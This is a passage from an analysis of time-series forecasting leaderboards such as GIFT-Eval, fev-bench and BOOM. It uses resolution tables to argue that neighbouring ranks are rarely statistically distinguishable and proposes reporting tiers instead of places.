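The signed-rank test checks which entry does better on a typical dataset, while the leaderboard orders entries by their average error, so the two can disagree. Suppose entry A has 1% lower error than entry B on 27 datasets and 40% higher error on the 28th. If every dataset has the same weight, B is slightly ahead by geometric mean, but the signed-rank test finds strong evidence for A. Sikder and Pillutla found no test of the displayed average that kept its false alarm rate near 5% with 28 datasets.

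### GIFT-Eval's top ten

The table gives Vernier's results for all nine pairs of neighbours on 7 September 2026, in rank places.

| Places | Gap | Standard error | p-value | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.25 | 3.05 | 0.19 | 9.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.44 | 3.30 | 0.90 | 10.0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.94 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 2.9 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.91 | 2.24 | 0.69 | 6.7 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.07 | 2.29 | 0.98 | 6.8 |
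| 6 and 7 | 0.01 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 4.2 |
| 7 and 8 | 1.42 | 2.62 | 0.59 | 7.9 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.65 | 3.35 | 0.85 | 10.2 |
| 9 and 10 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 1.7 |

The median resolution is 6.8 places and the median gap is 0.91. The top ten spans 11.0 places, less than twice the median resolution.

Among neighbours in the ranking, only RegLab-AH-1 (ninth) and RacineCast-1-NC (tenth) differ significantly. Their gap is small but hardly varies between datasets. It is below the pair's resolution of 1.7, the gap a test would detect 80% of the time, but a smaller gap can still be significant in a single test. With nine independent tests of equally good pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 37%. After a Holm correction for multiple tests, the pair's p-value rises to 0.33 and no neighbours differ significantly.

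Entries further apart can sometimes be distinguished. The clustered test finds a difference in 12 of the 45 pairs, but none remains significant after correction for 45 tests. With an exact test based on sign combinations, one difference remains significant after correction, between third-placed LS-MoE and tenth-placed RacineCast-1-NC. Even the leader can't be distinguished from tenth place after correction, despite a gap of 11 places, because its advantage varies so much from dataset to dataset.

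These results don't depend much on any one dataset. Leaving out each in turn gives a resolution between 6.2 and 7.4 places. When Sikder and Pillutla added a true difference of 6.8 places to the resampled real data, the clustered test detected it 75% of the time, close to the intended 80%.

### Who led in late September

The top places on GIFT-Eval change so often that *TW3Cast* (2026), which presents one of the leading entries, dates every position it reports. In *OpenTSLM TeeMoE*, Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues (2026) compared their system with the other entries in late September and ranked it third. Their comparison also includes three foundation models that forecast on their own.

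| Place | Entry | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | STRIDE w/ Synapse | 15.41 |
| 2 | EXAONE Forecast Agent | 19.93 |
| 3 | OpenTSLM TeeMoE | 19.99 |
| 4 | TW3Cast | 20.34 |
| 5 | LS-MoE | 20.41 |
| 15 | TimesFM-3 | 29.22 |
| 38 | Toto-2.0 (largest version) | 46.06 |
| 46 | Chronos-2 | 49.67 |

Second and fifth place are only 0.48 places apart. Even the most precise pair in the early September top ten had a resolution of 1.7 places, so the benchmark can't show that TeeMoE is third rather than second or fifth. TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 are about 20 places apart, three times the resolution of the top ten, so the difference between them is probably real.

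The leading systems may be hard to separate partly because they combine the same kinds of forecasters. Synapse averages several foundation models and changes their weights over the forecast horizon. CastStar uses a trained component to select or weight candidate forecasts. TeeMoE predicts how eight models will rank on a given series, weights their forecasts accordingly and blends the result with Toto-FnF, a public ensemble of ten models. A language model then makes a small correction. RacineCast-1 also uses Toto-FnF.

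By 13 November, the leaderboard had 170 entries and its ranks had become less precise. Its resolution had risen to 17.3 places, while the median gap had fallen to 0.48. The growth in entries explains only part of this change, since their number rose by a third while the resolution more than doubled. The new entries are probably also clustered near the top, so a small change in error moves an entry past more of the others.

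### The other leaderboards

Sikder and Pillutla ran Vernier on every other forecasting leaderboard that publishes each entry's score on each task. Rank places aren't comparable between a leaderboard with 21 entries and one with 128, so the table gives them as percentage points of win rate. The comparison is still rough because the leaderboards have different entries.

| Leaderboard | Sources | Resolution | Median gap | Ratio | Neighbours separated |
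|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, 7 September | 28 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
| fev-bench | 39 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
| fev-bench-mini | 15 | 15.3 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 1 of 9 |
| TIME, by MASE rank | 39 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 1 of 9 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 19 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 19 | 0 of 9 |
| BOOM, each series a source | 2,554 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
| BOOM, grouped by domain | 23 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5 of 9 |

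On every leaderboard except BOOM, the gaps between neighbouring models are several times smaller than the smallest difference the benchmark can detect. Among these leaderboards, fev-bench has the lowest ratio of detectable difference to gap because its neighbouring models are further apart, not because it is more precise than GIFT-Eval was in September. fev-bench-mini is about half as precise as the full suite, so it is useful for catching large mistakes but not for choosing between good models.

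Changing the averaging rule doesn't help much. Under the geometric mean, which TIME displays, the clustered test separates no neighbouring models in TIME's ranking, and the smallest difference it can detect is again 11 times the gap between neighbours. Under fev-bench's skill score, it is 3.9 times the gap.

Leaderboards also give new models ranks that the data can't support. In November 2026, the newly released Timestral ranked 11th on GIFT-Eval, third on TIME and fourth on fev-bench, but none of the three could distinguish its performance from that of the entry directly above or below it.

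The averages for parts of a benchmark are even less certain. GIFT-Eval's website has tabs for individual horizons, frequencies, domains and types of variate. Sikder and Pillutla analysed the ten tabs that cover at least six datasets. The ratio of resolution to gap runs from 6.9 for short horizons, with 55 tasks, to 43 for economics and finance, with six tasks. Three of the ten tabs have a different leader from the main list, but none can reliably distinguish any two models that are next to each other in its ranking.

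All of GIFT-Eval's economics and finance data comes from M4, so anyone who counts M4 as one source has no independent evidence from which to estimate an error. The other six domains have at most five datasets each. A model's lead on the healthcare tab therefore gives almost no statistical support for choosing it over the runner-up.

### What counts as a source

BOOM separates all nine pairs of neighbours if each of its 2,554 series counts as an independent source. If series with the same domain label count as one source, there are 23 sources, one of which contains 44% of the data, and BOOM separates only five pairs. Grouping the series by both domain and type of measurement gives 36 sources and six separable pairs.

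All of BOOM's series come from Datadog's own systems. On GIFT-Eval, Sikder and Pillutla also tried merging related datasets, such as the three from BizITObs, into one source, and by that standard BOOM would be a single source. Whether its series are independent depends on the question. One can reasonably treat them as a large sample when asking which model best forecasts Datadog's monitoring data, though services that fail together are still related. One would need data from several companies to find out which model would do best at another company.

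GIFT-Eval's result depends less on this judgement. Merging its 28 datasets into 19 sources changes the resolution only from 6.80 to 6.75 places. On fev-bench, Sikder and Pillutla removed the 14 families that share or may share data with GIFT-Eval, to check whether the two leaderboards' results came from the same evidence. The remaining 25 families didn't separate any adjacent models in the ranking either.

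### Tiers instead of places

A benchmark that can't distinguish neighbouring entries can still show which entries are clearly behind the leader. Sikder and Pillutla group the leader in one tier with every entry that the test can't distinguish from it. The table shows GIFT-Eval's leading tier on 7 September under different rules.

| Rule | Test | Leader | Entries in the tier | Includes TimesFM-3 |
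|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank on MASE | Clustered | STRIDE w/ Synapse | 3 | No |
| Mean rank on CRPS | Clustered | STRIDE w/ Synapse | 3 | No |
| Geometric mean | Clustered | EXAONE-Forecast-Agent | 17 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Signed-rank | EXAONE-Forecast-Agent | 16 | Yes |

The top tier under mean rank consists of STRIDE w/ Synapse, EXAONE-Forecast-Agent and LS-MoE, which are all agentic pipelines. Under the geometric mean, it also includes TimesFM-3, a single pretrained model that anyone can download. Whether an open model ties with the best pipelines therefore depends on the averaging rule.

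Submitters say they provide no code for reproducing the results of nine of the top ten entries, compared with 55 of all 130 registered entries. A company that needs to run forecasts and chooses by the mean-rank tier would therefore want a system it probably can't rebuild. If it chose by the geometric mean instead, it could use TimesFM-3 without any established loss of accuracy.

Two entries in the same tier may still differ in accuracy. Under the geometric mean, the smallest difference in error that GIFT-Eval can detect is about 5%, so an entry with 3% more error than the leader will often stay in the leader's tier because there are too few datasets to exclude it. A benchmark with less data would have larger tiers. The test compares each entry only with the leader, so a tier doesn't show how its other members compare with one another.

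TimesFM-3 loses to the leading pipelines often enough for the difference in ranks to be significant, but the margins may be small. For a user who cares about the size of the errors, the geometric mean is more relevant than the ranks, and there is a reasonable case for the open model. A user who needs the best forecast on as many kinds of data as possible has more reason to prefer the pipelines.

### Errors that a resolution leaves out

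All these calculations assume that the datasets are roughly a random sample from a wider population of forecasting problems. In fact, benchmark builders chose data that was public, clean enough and already known to forecasters, and a standard error can't correct for the kinds of data they left out. If no hospital publishes its hourly bed occupancy, for example, resampling the benchmark can't show how well models forecast it. Uncertainty about how models will perform in a new field is therefore greater than the published intervals indicate.

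The standard error also omits anything that affects a model in the same way on every dataset. For example, giving a model too short a history worsens its scores on every dataset, but the scores can remain just as consistent. When different teams have run the models being compared, sampling error is therefore only a lower bound on the uncertainty.

Shchur and colleagues considered another established method, the Nemenyi test, which also starts from average ranks. They rejected it because it often misses real differences and shows only whether two models differ, not by how much. A resolution has a similar limitation because it is a median across pairs, whose own resolutions on GIFT-Eval range from 1.7 to 10.2 places. For choosing between two particular models, the interval for that pair is more useful. fev-bench publishes these intervals, and Vernier can compute them for the other leaderboards.
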